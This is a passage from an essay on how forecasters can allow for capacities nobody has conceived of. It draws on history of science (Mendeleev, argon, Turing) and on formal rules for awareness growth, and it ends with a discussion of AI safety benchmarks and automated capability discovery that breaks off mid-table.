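| Melting point | Between those of aluminium and indium | About 30°C, far below both |

The table's third row is not an independent success, because atomic volume is atomic weight divided by density (69 / 6 = 11.5), so it follows from the first two rows. But the forecast did not bring about the discovery. Lecoq de Boisbaudran had never heard of it when he identified gallium from its spectrum.

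Mendeleev departed from his own formula when he predicted the atomic weight of eka-aluminium. Scerri and Worrall calculate that the formula would have given 70.9. He published "about 69", which was closer to the true value, and never explained the change. He seems to have relied on judgement he did not write down, so other chemists could not have learned it from his textbook.

### The column nobody predicted

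In 1894, Lord Rayleigh and William Ramsay found a new gas in air, which they called argon. Its molecular weight was about 40. Argon's atomic weight would be 20 if each molecule had two atoms, as in every gaseous element then known, or 40 if each molecule was a single atom. Neither value fitted an empty place in the periodic table.

Rayleigh and Ramsay settled the question by measuring the speed of sound in the gas. From that they worked out γ, the ratio of the heat needed to warm the gas at constant pressure to the heat needed at constant volume. An equation by the physicist Rudolf Clausius then gives the share of the molecules' energy that goes into moving from place to place:

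$$\frac{K}{H} = \frac{3}{2}(\gamma - 1).$$

The ratio of a gas's specific heats, γ, can be used to calculate the share of its molecules' energy that comes from moving from place to place. For oxygen, γ is about 1.40 and the share is 0.6, because its paired atoms also rotate around each other. For argon, γ was 1.66 and the share was 0.99, which left almost no energy for rotation, so argon's molecules were probably single atoms with a weight of 39.9. But potassium (39.1) and calcium (40.1) already occupied that part of the periodic table. Rayleigh and Ramsay wrote that if argon was a single element, there was reason to doubt whether the periodic classification was complete.

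Chemists eventually gave argon, helium, neon, krypton and xenon their own column in the periodic table. According to Scerri and Worrall, neither Mendeleev nor anyone else had predicted any of these noble gases.

Chemists could not have inferred argon's existence from the atomic weights of the elements on either side of it. Chlorine has an atomic weight of 35.5 and potassium 39.1, a difference of 3.6. Calcium and scandium, further along the same row, differ by 4.0, and no element is missing between them. Mendeleev's formula could not help with an empty column, because the elements above and below each place were missing too. He could predict missing elements in the columns he knew, but he could not infer a new column from them.

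In 1869, chemists could have described the noble gases without having a name for them. Any chemist would have understood the sentence "There is a family of gases that combine with nothing." Henry Cavendish had even found some evidence in 1785, when he removed the oxygen and nitrogen from a sample of air and was left with a tiny bubble that would not react. But chemists had no reason to pick that sentence out of all the others they could have written.

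Mendeleev also lacked the concept of atomic number, the number of protons in the nucleus, which physicists later used to order the elements. Atomic weights rise in irregular steps, so he could not tell how many elements were missing between two known ones. Atomic numbers are whole numbers, so anyone can count the gaps. The new concept made possible a kind of forecast that more careful use of atomic weights could not have produced.

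After the noble gases got their own column in the periodic table, Mendeleev tried to extend it. He believed that the ether, the substance then supposed to carry light waves, was a very light noble gas, and he named it newtonium. He divided each noble gas's atomic weight by that of the one above it, skipping neon, and got 1.56 for xenon and krypton, 2.15 for krypton and argon, and 9.5 for argon and helium. From these he extrapolated a ratio of 23.6 for helium and newtonium, which gave newtonium an atomic weight of about 0.17 (4 ÷ 23.6). In 1904, he wrote that it seemed "impossible to deny" that elements lighter than hydrogen exist, but none do. The arithmetic resembled his earlier work, but this time he was extrapolating past the edge of the table, with known elements on only one side.

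A forecaster of human-AI systems could draw up a grid of professions and tasks and sensibly estimate an empty cell from the cells around it. She should expect her estimates to be less accurate at the edges, and she won't be able to tell from the grid that it needs another axis.

### Stanford's unconceived alternatives

Argon surprised chemists who had a good scheme with a column missing. The philosopher Kyle Stanford thinks that scientists are often in this position with whole theories. His book *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) argues as follows:

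1. Scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out its rivals.
2. This is reliable only if the true theory, or something close to it, is among the ones they considered.
3. Again and again, scientists have failed to think of theories that the evidence of their day supported equally well, and that later scientists accepted.
4. So today's scientists have probably failed to think of some too.

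One of Stanford's cases is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity. Darwin proposed that every part of a parent's body sends tiny particles to the reproductive organs, which pass them on. Stanford argues that Darwin never seriously considered that parent and child might be alike because both grow from the same hereditary material, which the parent's body did not produce.

An 1887 experiment by Albert Michelson and Edward Morley was meant to decide between two views of how the Earth moves through the ether, as Brown (2016) explains in *Philosophy of Science circa 1950–2000*. The result supported the view Michelson had hoped to refute. Physicists now reject both views and take the result to show that there is no ether. A forecaster who had split 100% of the probability between the two views would have assigned zero probability to the right answer.

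A common reply is that science has improved, so past failures are a poor guide to future ones. Michael Devitt argues this on the grounds that scientists' methods are better than they used to be. Ludwig Fahrbach adds that the amount of scientific work doubles every 15 to 20 years. If so, about half of all scientific work dates from the last doubling, and Stanford's cases come from a small early part of the record. Stanford has answered that peer review, research grants and long professional training may also make scientists more conservative, and so less likely to think of radical alternatives. Both effects could be real, and counting papers won't show which is larger.

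Other philosophers reply that later theories usually keep much of the earlier ones. Engineers still use Newton's mechanics to design bridges. Theirs seems to me the more useful reply for forecasting, because an alternative nobody has thought of harms a forecast only where it would change the answer. An astronomer in 1850 had never imagined relativity but could still predict eclipses.

Stanford also accepts that scientists don't always argue by elimination. For example, they can show that fossils come from living things by studying how remains turn to stone. Direct evidence of this kind is often available for capacities. Sumner's port showed that one engineer could direct the conversion of a large program, and that will remain true whatever new theories people conceive. But a company is arguing by elimination if it says people cannot misuse its model because its testers tried every method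 they knew. The past failures Stanford documents count against that claim.

### What literacy changed among the Vai

People who acquire a new tool may also change in ways that existing theories get wrong. By the 1960s, several scholars thought that writing had changed how people reason. The anthropologist Jack Goody and the literary historian Ian Watt argued in 1963 that the alphabet helped the ancient Greeks develop logic. But most people learn to read at school, which made it hard to separate the effects of reading from those of everything else schools teach.

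The psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole studied literacy among the Vai people of Liberia, who have their own script, in which each character stands for a syllable. A Vai speaker invented it in the nineteenth century. In the 1970s, men usually learned it from a friend or relative, without going to school, and used it for letters and accounts. Other Vai learned Arabic to recite the Qur'an, some learned English at school, and many could not read at all. For *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981), Scribner and Cole compared these groups on tests of sorting, memory, logical reasoning and communication.

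Men who could read only the Vai script generally did no better at sorting or logical puzzles than men who could not read. English schooling had larger effects, especially on how well people explained their answers. Vai literacy made a difference in narrower skills. Vai readers gave fuller instructions when explaining a board game to someone who did not know it, as a letter writer must do for an absent reader. They were also better at understanding sentences played one syllable at a time. Vai writing doesn't mark where words end, so its readers get a lot of practice at working this out. People who had learned the Qur'an were better at recalling a growing list of words in order.

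Scholars predicted that literacy would change thinking, but they described the change in terms of general abilities such as abstraction and logic. They missed how much depends on what people do with a script. Scribner and Cole did not assign Vai men to learn the script, so some of the differences between those who knew it and those who didn't may have existed beforehand. This is less of a problem for their main finding, that men who knew the script did no better at logical puzzles, because men who chose to learn it would, if anything, have been expected to do better. A forecast that AI will make people better or worse "at thinking" has the same form as the prediction that failed among the Vai.

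### Three forecasts about people and computers

In 1957, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider kept notes on his working time and found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting ready to think. On one occasion, he calculated for several hours to make the results of six experiments comparable, then compared them in a few seconds. This convinced him that a close partnership with a computer would let people think in new ways, and he described such a partnership in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960).

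Licklider foresaw people working with computers in real time, through screens and over a network of shared machines. He expected people to set the goals, supply the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work. He also cited an Air Force estimate that computers would not do much problem-solving of military significance on their own before 1980. By that estimate, there would be about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

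The partnership between people and computers has lasted far longer than 15 years, and Licklider was partly wrong about how they would divide the work. In Sumner's port, the model did much of the judging as well as the writing. Licklider described the machines' share as "routine", but much of this work would not have seemed routine to him. He was also too optimistic about speech recognition, a concept he understood well. He reported that several organisations would gladly undertake to build a machine that recognised 2,000 spoken words within five years, but it took much longer.

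Douglas Engelbart's 1962 report, which imagined a writing machine, also describes an architect designing a house on a steep hillside. He sits at a screen about three feet across. When he points to two places on the site, the machine shows the distance and the difference in height between them. As he works, he builds linked lists of the reasons behind the design. Architects today would recognise most of this. In 1968, Engelbart's team publicly demonstrated a working system with a mouse, linked documents and a screen that two people could share at a distance.

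Engelbart described all this in terms of what a trained person could do. He expected users to spend a long time learning his system, as they would a musical instrument, and it included a five-key keyset that users pressed in combinations. Most people never wanted to learn it. He underestimated how much of the benefit would go to beginners using machines that needed hardly any training. He also called the computer a "clerk", which draws, measures and files whatever the architect asks for, while the design remains the architect's own.

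Ten years before Licklider, the mathematician Alan Turing made a prediction about a concept itself. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) describes an "imitation game", in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. He thought the machine would need a memory of about a billion binary digits. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at that rate for fifty years could just about have filled it (60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 is roughly 1.1 billion). He wanted a faster method, and suggested building a simple machine that could learn as a child does.

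Turing's 1950 forecast included a number, a date and a test, but its date was about 25 years too early. In five-minute games that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran in 2025, interrogators judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a character.

Turing's other prediction was that by the end of the century the use of words would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". In Kuhn's terms, he predicted that people would move the boundary of a kind. He didn't need the later concept of thinking to do this, only the word and the direction its use would shift. But he gave no way to judge whether the prediction had come true. In 2000, people said that a slow computer was "thinking", but anyone who meant it literally could expect an argument. AI companies now offer models with a "thinking"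 mode, and people still argue about whether machines think. Turing seems to have assumed that people would accept that machines think once they performed well enough, but when programs began to do well at his game, many people decided that the game was a poor test of thinking.

### The effect of hindsight

These cases are all famous, which makes them a poor sample. Mendeleev's record shows how much the choice of cases matters. If we count only gallium, scandium and germanium, the three elements that made him famous as a forecaster, he was right every time. Scerri and Worrall mention nine further predictions, of which five succeeded, bringing his record to 8 out of 12. In 1904, he also left six places for new elements between hydrogen and lithium. Nobody has found any of them, so including them lowers his record to 8 out of 18. Scerri and Worrall avoid a simple count because Mendeleev had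 better grounds for some predictions than for others, but they attribute his reputation for consistent success to selection bias.

Licklider and Engelbart are also difficult cases because they helped make their forecasts come true. In 1962, Licklider took charge of a computing programme at the Pentagon's research agency, and the programme funded Engelbart's laboratory. Someone who foresaw the same machines but had no budget might have been forgotten, as might someone who described equally well a way of working with computers that never caught on.

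The failures are a biased sample too. People write about the noble gases because a whole column was missing from the periodic table, but they rarely write about schemes that turned out to be complete. We can learn from these cases how a forecast misses a concept, but we can't estimate how often this happens. Kuhn had similar doubts, and by 1990 he thought that he and his colleagues had overemphasised historical case studies as evidence about how science works. A list of forecasts fixed in advance, such as the hundred technical innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967, avoids some of this bias because whoever scores it must also count the forgotten entries.

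## How to assign probability to possibilities nobody has thought of

A forecaster who knows her list of possibilities is incomplete can add an entry for "something else". She then has to decide how probable that entry is, and how to change her other probabilities if somebody later works out what the "something else" is. Philosophers and economists disagree about both questions.

### Why the list has to be complete

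Bayesians treat a probability as a degree of belief. They require the probabilities of a complete list of mutually exclusive possibilities to add up to 1, and they use Bayes' theorem to revise them when evidence E arrives:

$$P(H_i \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H_i)\,P(H_i)}{\sum_j P(E \mid H_j)\,P(H_j)}.$$

The denominator in Bayes' theorem adds up the probability of the evidence over every hypothesis on the list. If the true hypothesis is missing, the sum leaves it out, and the probability it should have received is divided among the others.

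Suppose a manager learns that a team finished a month's work in a week. She can think of two explanations, that they secretly hired help or that they cut corners, and gives each a probability of 0.5. She would expect such speed only 2% of the time with hired help and 1% of the time with cut corners. Bayes' theorem still gives hired help a probability of two thirds and cut corners one third, because it compares the explanations only with each other. If the team had found a new way of working with AI, no amount of further evidence would lead her to that explanation. Adding it with a probability of 0 would not help, since 0 multiplied by anything is 0.

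In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson study what a forecaster should do when she thinks of an explanation she had missed. Philosophers and economists call this awareness growth, and it differs from ordinary learning because it changes the list of possibilities. Steele and Stefánsson count a person as aware of a possibility only if she could use it in her decision without further evidence or reflection. By this definition, physicists who had no concept of relativity were unaware of a possibility, and so is a conservationist who releases a moth to eat an invasive cactus and doesn't think of the moth becoming a pest. The conservationist's gap is easier to fill, but until someone fills it, it damages a forecast in the same way.

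### The catch-all and the complaints against it

The usual remedy is to add a catch-all hypothesis, "something not on this list". Risk analysts have used one for decades. In 1981, Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick defined a risk as a set of triplets, each with a scenario, its probability and its consequences. To meet the objection that no list of scenarios is ever complete, they added a category called "other". They thought an analyst could estimate its probability from evidence, as with any other scenario, and that this evidence included the absence of such accidents so far.

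Many philosophers think a catch-all hypothesis is too easy a solution. One complaint is that nobody has a principled way to choose the catch-all's probability before the evidence comes in. Another is that nobody can say how likely the evidence would be if the catch-all were true. Wesley Salmon wrote in 1990 of its "utter intractability".

In the manager's case, the conclusion depends heavily on the likelihood. Suppose she gives "something else" a probability of 0.1 and the two explanations 0.45 each. The table shows the probabilities she should assign after seeing the team's speed, under two guesses about how often an unknown explanation would produce it.

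| Chance of such speed if the explanation is "something else" | Hired help | Cut corners | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 62% | 31% | 7% |
| 50% | 14% | 7% | 79% |

The manager has no obvious way to choose between 1% and 50% for the catch-all's probability, but hired help stays twice as probable as cut corners whichever she chooses. Salmon therefore proposed that scientists compare the theories they have rather than try to calculate the catch-all's probability. Abner Shimony had suggested something similar in 1970, with each investigation considering only its own limited set of possibilities. This works for choosing between two theories, but it doesn't help a manager decide whether to investigate further, because she needs to know how likely it is that both explanations are wrong.

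There is also evidence that people make their catch-alls too small. In 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. Some people got a version that left out several major causes, such as flat batteries and empty tanks. They should have added the probability of those causes to "all other problems", but they added only a small part of it, even though they knew about the missing causes. Forecasters are unlikely to do better with capacities for which they have no concept.

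### De Canson's defence

De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that the complaints confuse not knowing what a possibility contains with knowing nothing about it. Her example is a person with a wrapped book who has heard of novels and poetry but not of short stories. The person can't say what else the book might be, but if the friend who gave it loves experimental literature, "neither a novel nor poetry" may be the best bet. Similarly, a physicist who has read about the many theories that scientists have abandoned has grounds for expecting today's theories to fail too. Kyle Stanford's record of unconceived alternatives is evidence of the same kind.

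She also doubts that anyone can say what makes a catch-all less intelligible than an ordinary hypothesis. The book's owner can't list every book that is neither a novel nor poetry, but he can't list every novel either. He can give an example of such a book, such as a dictionary, and would recognise one if he unwrapped it. Someone with no training in physics may understand an ordinary hypothesis like "supersymmetry" no better than "some other theory".

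De Canson thinks the catch-all would be needed even if nobody ever became aware of anything new. In orthodox Bayesianism, a person who considers a proposition must also consider its negation, so anyone who considers "a novel or poetry" already considers "neither". When they hear about short stories, they divide "neither" into "short stories" and "something else". Their probabilities for novels and poetry need not change. On her account, awareness growth always means telling apart possibilities that one had lumped together.

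Steele and Stefánsson accept a catch-all for people who suspect they have missed something, but want a theory that also covers people who suspect nothing. They distinguish an objective catch-all, which contains every possibility missing from the list, from a subjective one, which contains whatever the person thinks she may have left out. They doubt that anyone can grasp the objective kind. This matters less than it seems for a forecaster, since anyone who writes "something else" on a list already suspects that the list is incomplete.

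A concept that changes the meaning of existing possibilities is a harder case for de Canson. Argon fitted into "some other element", and chemists went on meaning the same thing by "chlorine". The expert of 1500 who gave odds on seven, eight or nine planets could have added a catch-all that covered the later answer of six. But he could not have arrived at the new meaning of "planet" by dividing up the possibilities he already had.

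### Reverse Bayesianism

If a forecaster has no catch-all, a new possibility must take its probability from the old ones. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this in 2013, which they called reverse Bayesianism. Write $P$ for her probabilities before the list grows and $P^+$ for those afterwards. For any two old events A and B that exclude each other and have positive probability,

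$$\frac{P^+(A)}{P^+(B)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

Suppose she is forecasting what people will mostly use a new AI system for. Capacity A is writing new software, at 0.6, and capacity B is maintaining old software, at 0.4. She then thinks of a new capacity N, converting whole programs from one language to another, and gives it 0.25. That leaves 0.75 for the other two, which she divides in the old proportion:

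$$P^+(A) = 0.75 \times 0.6 = 0.45, \qquad P^+(B) = 0.75 \times 0.4 = 0.30.$$

The ratio is still 1.5. The name comes from running ordinary Bayesian updating backwards. If she later rules out N, she divides 0.45 and 0.30 by 0.75 and gets 0.6 and 0.4 again.

The rule is appealing because thinking of N gave her no reason to favor either A or B over the other, so she keeps their relative probabilities the same. But the rule doesn't provide the 0.25. She has to get that number from somewhere else, as she would for a catch-all.

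A catch-all would have saved her most of the revision. If she had started with 0.45 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.25 for "something else", she could have given N 0.15, kept 0.10 for "something else", and left A and B unchanged. This is useful for anyone who publishes forecasts, because readers may already have acted on the numbers for A and B.

### When the ratio should change

Suppose that thinking about conversion makes her realize that companies maintain many old programs only because replacing them costs too much. If conversion becomes cheap, some companies will stop maintaining those programs, even if conversion never becomes the main use of the system. She might reasonably end up with 0.55 for new software, 0.20 for maintenance and 0.25 for conversion, which raises the ratio of new software to maintenance from 1.5 to 2.75.

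Steele and Stefánsson give several counterexamples in which becoming aware of a new possibility changes the relative probabilities of the old ones. In one, you see your partner enter your best friend's house when she said she would be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend points out that they may be planning your surprise birthday party. You had not considered this, and it makes an affair less likely compared with an ordinary friendship. Similarly, the theory of relativity, which was new to physicists in 1905, changed how they compared existing hypotheses about whether the measured speed of light depends on how fast the observer is moving.

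Defenders of the rule can reply that in such cases the list first grows while the ratios stay fixed, and the person then learns something that changes the ratios. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because the friend who mentions the party supplies no new fact after making the suggestion. They seem right about the party. The reply works better for a forecaster who reads about Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, because she learns of a possible use and also learns that someone has made it work.

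The way the list grows matters too. Steele and Stefánsson distinguish expansion, which adds a possibility incompatible with all the old ones, from refinement, which splits old ones. A tenant who wonders whether her rent will rise or stay the same expands her list when she realises that the landlord might sell the flat. She refines it when she realises that interest rates might change, because each outcome for the rent can occur with or without a change in rates.

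Splitting a possibility in two can change the relative probabilities of possibilities you had already considered, as an example from the philosopher Anna Mahtani shows. You are about to see a fair coin tossed, and you think every coin of its type has a lion on the tails side, so you give heads and a lion 0.5 each. Then you realise that some of these coins have Stonehenge there instead. If you think one in five do, heads stays at 0.5, but a lion falls to 0.4 and Stonehenge gets 0.1. The ratio of heads to a lion is now 5 to 4, whereas reverse Bayesianism would have kept the two equal.

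The conversion example involves both kinds of growth. Conversion is a new main use, which expands the list, but "conversion is cheap" also divides each of the old possibilities, that people mostly write new software or mostly maintain old software, into worlds where it is true and worlds where it is false. New concepts for human-AI capacities will often do both. Steele and Stefánsson leave open whether a pure expansion could rationally change how someone compares the old possibilities when she sets the new one aside. They conclude that rationality does not always require the ratio to stay fixed. The ratio stays fixed when the new concept is irrelevant to comparing A and B, and she has to check this for each pair.

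### Evidence nobody foresaw

People often learn a new concept and evidence about it at the same time. For these cases, the economist Piermont (2021), in *Unforeseen Evidence*, proposes a rule he calls extended Bayesianism. A person first extends her old probabilities to cover the new distinctions, keeping the totals the same, and then updates on the evidence in the ordinary way.

In his example, a patient might have disease A, B or C, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. His doctor calls to say that C comes in two variants, C1 and C2, and that his tests rule out C2. The patient had never heard of the variants, so he had no probability for what he has just learned. If he splits C equally, each variant gets 1/8. He removes C2 and divides everything else by the remaining 7/8:

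$$A: \tfrac{1}{2} \div \tfrac{7}{8} = \tfrac{4}{7}, \qquad B: \tfrac{1}{4} \div \tfrac{7}{8} = \tfrac{2}{7}, \qquad C1: \tfrac{1}{8} \div \tfrac{7}{8} = \tfrac{1}{7}.$$

A is still twice as likely as B, because the news ruled out no part of either. The equal split between C1 and C2 was only an assumption. If almost every case of C is C1, the probability of A barely rises above 1/2, and if almost every case is C2, it rises to nearly 2/3. The patient therefore gets a range from the rule and needs medical knowledge to narrow it. Reverse Bayesianism is the special case in which the news rules nothing out.

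The range of permitted probabilities can become very wide when the news concerns a dimension that cuts across all the old possibilities. Suppose the forecaster with 0.6 for new software and 0.4 for maintenance learns that most users will have several copies of the model check each other's work, which she had never considered. If this is true in 10% of the cases where new software wins and 90% of those where maintenance wins, new software falls from 60% to about 14%. With the percentages reversed, it rises to about 93%. Extended Bayesianism permits either result, and its only firm requirement here is that anything she had at 0 stays at 0. Piermont compares such evidence to a paradigm shift and thinks the lack of constraint is correct, since her old probabilities contain no information about the new dimension.

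A forecaster therefore can't choose a rule in advance that will protect her probabilities from revision. If a missing concept is a new axis, like the column of noble gases in the periodic table, almost any revision may be reasonable.

### Expecting to become more aware

People can often tell when they are likely to have missed something. Steele and Stefánsson's main example is solar geoengineering, in which governments would spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Nobody has tried it at the scale needed, so a policy-maker has good reason to expect side effects that she can't yet describe. She can include them in her decision by assigning a probability and a value to a "subjective catch-all", which stands for the possibilities she hasn't thought of.

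Suppose she gives the outcomes she has listed a total probability of 0.9 and expects geoengineering to be worth +10 on average if one of them occurs. She gives the catch-all 0.1 and a value of −120. The whole plan is then worth

$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-120) = -3,$$

so she should reject it, even though she would approve it if she considered only the listed outcomes. She can also work backwards. At a probability of 0.1, the unlisted outcomes would have to be worse than −90 on average to change her decision. It may be easier to judge whether they could be that bad than to choose an exact value for them.

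Some writers doubt that policy-makers can value outcomes they can't describe. The philosopher Laurie Paul thinks that people in this position can rely only on how much they value discovery in general. Steele and Stefánsson reply that policy-makers have other evidence, such as how badly the unforeseen effects of earlier technologies disrupted nature and society.

They also argue for a constraint on her probabilities, which they call Awareness Reflection. If the only thing that will happen between now and some later time is that she becomes more aware, her probability for A today should equal the average of the probabilities she might have then, weighted by how likely she thinks each is:

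$$P(A) = \sum_i P(P^+_i)\, P^+_i(A).$$

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance of sun tomorrow, but is certain she will lower it to 30% once she thinks of a kind of weather she has overlooked. Someone could charge her 40 cents today for a bet that pays a dollar if the sun shines, then buy it back for 30 cents after she lowers her estimate. She would lose 10 cents whatever the weather. If she can foresee this, she should say 30% now.

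The constraint allows her probabilities to change a lot, as long as the possible changes average to zero. Suppose she gives sun and cloud 0.4 each and "some other weather" 0.2. She expects that learning what the other weather is will move her to either 0.6 for sun and 0.2 for cloud or the reverse, with equal chances. Her expected probability for sun is then $0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.4$, the same as now. But she is certain that one will end up three times as likely as the other, which breaks the fixed ratio that reverse Bayesianism requires.

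To use Awareness Reflection, a forecaster needs some idea of how her views tend to change, which she can get from her old forecasts. If she had to raise her estimate of "something else" after each of her last five lists, she should probably raise it on the next one before publishing. Awareness Reflection also applies only if becoming more aware does not change her in other ways. This may limit its use for human-AI capacities, since someone who has worked with a new system for a year may have different goals as well as more concepts.

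### Shackle's potential surprise

The English economist G. L. S. Shackle thought probability was the wrong tool for most important decisions. A firm that builds a factory in the wrong town can't repeat the decision a hundred times and average the results. He also objected to the catch-all, which he called the residual hypothesis. Because probabilities must add up to one, someone who uses them has to give some probability to a hypothesis with no content. She also has to take probability away from old hypotheses whenever she thinks of a new one, even if nothing has made the old ones seem less possible.

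In *Expectation in Economics* (1949), he proposed asking instead how surprised a person would be if something happened. The answer runs from zero, for something she sees no obstacle to, up to a maximum for something she thinks impossible. If $y$ is the degree of potential surprise, then

$$y(A \text{ or } B) = \min\{y(A),\, y(B)\}.$$

A forecaster would be no more surprised to learn that "A or B" had happened than to learn that the less surprising of the two had happened. In a complete list of possibilities, at least one must have a surprise of zero, since otherwise she would expect to be surprised whatever happened. But any number of them can have a surprise of zero.

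Degrees that measure obstacles to belief don't need to add up to one, because a person can see no obstacle to several rival possibilities at once. On a scale from 0 (no obstacle) to 10, the forecaster might give new software 0, maintenance 2 and "something else" 0. If she then thinks of conversion, she can give it 1 without changing the others. If she knows nothing, she can give everything 0. With probabilities, she might express ignorance by giving three possibilities a third each, but she would have to change these to a quarter each if she noticed that one of them was really two.

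A serious drawback of Shackle's measure is that it does not add up small risks. Suppose a company fears ten independent failures, each with a probability of 5%. The chance of at least one is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. If each failure would instead cause a surprise of 3, the surprise at seeing at least one is also 3, however many failures the company adds to the list. This is a bad property for safety work, where trouble often comes from many individually unlikely events.

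Someone with only degrees of surprise can't calculate an average cost either, so they can't work out how much to spend on a safeguard. Shackle thought decision-makers don't calculate averages anyway. In his account, they focus on the one gain and one loss for each option that most hold their attention, given how large and how surprising they are, and largely ignore everything in between. This may describe some managers well, but it is poor advice for a government dividing a budget.

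Degrees of surprise are also hard to check. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70% probability, about seventy of them should happen. Giving an event a surprise of zero means only that she sees nothing to prevent it, so if she does this for all hundred, almost any number of them could happen without contradicting her.

### What to do with "some capacity not on this list"

The approaches give a forecaster different instructions, and some of them apply only after somebody has described the new capacity.

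| Approach | Before anyone has described it | Once somebody has |
|---|---|---|
| Catch-all, as de Canson defends it | Give it a probability, based on whatever she knows about how such lists fail | Take the new capacity's probability out of the catch-all |
| Salmon's comparison of known theories | Compare only the listed capacities, and give no probability that any of them is right | Add the new one and compare again |
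| Reverse Bayesianism | No instruction | Reduce the old probabilities in proportion |
| Awareness Reflection | Move each probability to where she expects it to be, on average, once she knows more | No instruction |
| Extended Bayesianism | No instruction | Split the old entries, keep their totals, then remove what the evidence rules out |
| Potential surprise | Ask how surprised she would be to see an unlisted capacity | Give the new one its own degree, and leave the old ones unless she has a reason to change them |

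For most forecasters, the best starting point is to assign a probability to a catch-all category covering every possibility nobody has thought of. A company deciding how much to spend on monitoring can't use a degree of surprise or wait until the capacity has a name. De Canson argues persuasively that forecasters can assign this probability without knowing what the category contains. The economist Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, applies Sandy Zabell's work on new species to research funders, who can use counts of past discoveries to judge how likely the next one is to be new.

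Suppose the company listed likely uses before each of its last six releases, and twice the most important use was not on the list. One in three is a sensible first guess for the next release. Six cases are very few, so a range such as 15% to 60% would reflect the uncertainty better than a single figure. De Canson thinks that ranges of probabilities deserve more attention for catch-alls. The company can then check whether its decision changes anywhere within the range, as the policy-maker did with geoengineering. Shackle's question is still useful, because a manager who writes 2% for "something else" but admits that an unlisted use wouldn't surprise her at all has probably written the wrong number.

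The probability she gives to "something not on this list" also depends on how broadly she words the other entries. The Bun port falls under "writing software", but if her list has only the narrower entry "suggesting the next few lines of code", the port belongs in the catch-all. She therefore has to decide what each entry covers before she chooses a number for the catch-all.

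## Searching AI systems for unnamed abilities and estimating how many remain

A company can leave less to the catch-all by searching its current AI system for abilities nobody listed. The search also produces evidence about how many it missed. If the last hundred tests turned up ten abilities that earlier tests had not, there are probably more to find. Ecologists and linguists have long used this reasoning to estimate how many species or words they have not yet seen, and researchers have now applied it to language models.

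### What safety benchmarks look for

Most tests of AI systems are benchmarks, sets of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, sorted 210 AI safety benchmarks by whether people in the field are aware of the risk each one tests for and whether they understand it.

| State of knowledge about the risk | Example | Benchmarks |
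|---|---|---|
| Aware of it and understand it | Offensive language | 170 |
| Aware of it but don't fully understand it | New ways round a model's safeguards | 33 |
| Understand it from other research but overlook it in safety tests | Worse performance on data unlike the training data | 5 |
| Neither aware of it nor understand it | Several models copying each other's behaviour | 2 |

For one of the two benchmarks in the last row, Ethan Perez and colleagues had language models write the test questions. The other, LLMArena, puts several models in a shared environment. Yu and colleagues call their counts indicative. They searched only for papers that used the word "benchmark", so they would have missed open-ended attempts to break a model that were not published as benchmarks.

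The count is low partly because nobody can write or score a test item without at least a description of the ability. When a test turns up something unexpected, somebody names it and writes a new benchmark, which belongs in the first row. This happened with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

Most of these benchmarks would also miss a capacity that a person and a model have only together. Of the 210, 143 rely on single exchanges with a model, so someone like Jarred Sumner can't read the output and change the instructions.

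### Letting one model test another

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, gave the job of inventing tests to a language model. One model, which they call the scientist, writes tasks for another, the subject. The two can be copies of the same model. Each round has four steps:

1. The scientist sees a random sample from an archive of earlier tasks. The archive starts with trivial ones, such as repeating "Hello, world!"
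2. It writes a new family of tasks as a computer program, with instructions and a way to score the answers. It also has to state which capability the tasks measure.
3. It compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive, and discards it unless it finds it "interestingly new".
4. The subject attempts the tasks several times. Consistent success goes into the archive as a capability, and consistent failure as a failure mode.

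In the main experiment, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, played both parts for 5,000 rounds. This produced 1,330 task families in 25 clusters and cost about 10 cents per task. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues, a version the researchers could not find online. Another task was to reverse the words of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", capitalise each word and change "dog" to "cat". GPT-4o reversed and capitalised the words but did not change "dog" to "cat".

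The researchers then asked people recruited online to check the tasks and the scores. The participants considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. To compare the automatic scores with the human ones, Lu and colleagues used the F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where P is the share of the answers passed by the automatic scorer that people also passed, and R is the share of the answers passed by people that the scorer also passed. Perfect agreement would give 1, and the result was 0.86. The automatic scorer was slightly too generous, and agreement fell on the tasks that people rated "very difficult". Those tasks matter most in a search for surprising abilities, and they are also the ones on which the human judges are most likely to be wrong.

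At the end of the run, about 20% of the proposals still counted as interestingly new, so the search had not run out of new tasks.

### The vocabulary of the proposing model

One objection is that the scientist learned its concepts from human writing, so it will propose tests of abilities that people can already describe. The method supports this objection because the scientist has to write down the capability each task measures and also decides which tasks count as new. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) similarly prompts for an "interestingly different" family of tasks and the specific capability it measures.

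The objection gets further support from a comparison of three of the runs in Lu and colleagues' experiments, each of 5,000 rounds.

| Model that wrote the tasks | Model that attempted them | New task families |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 |
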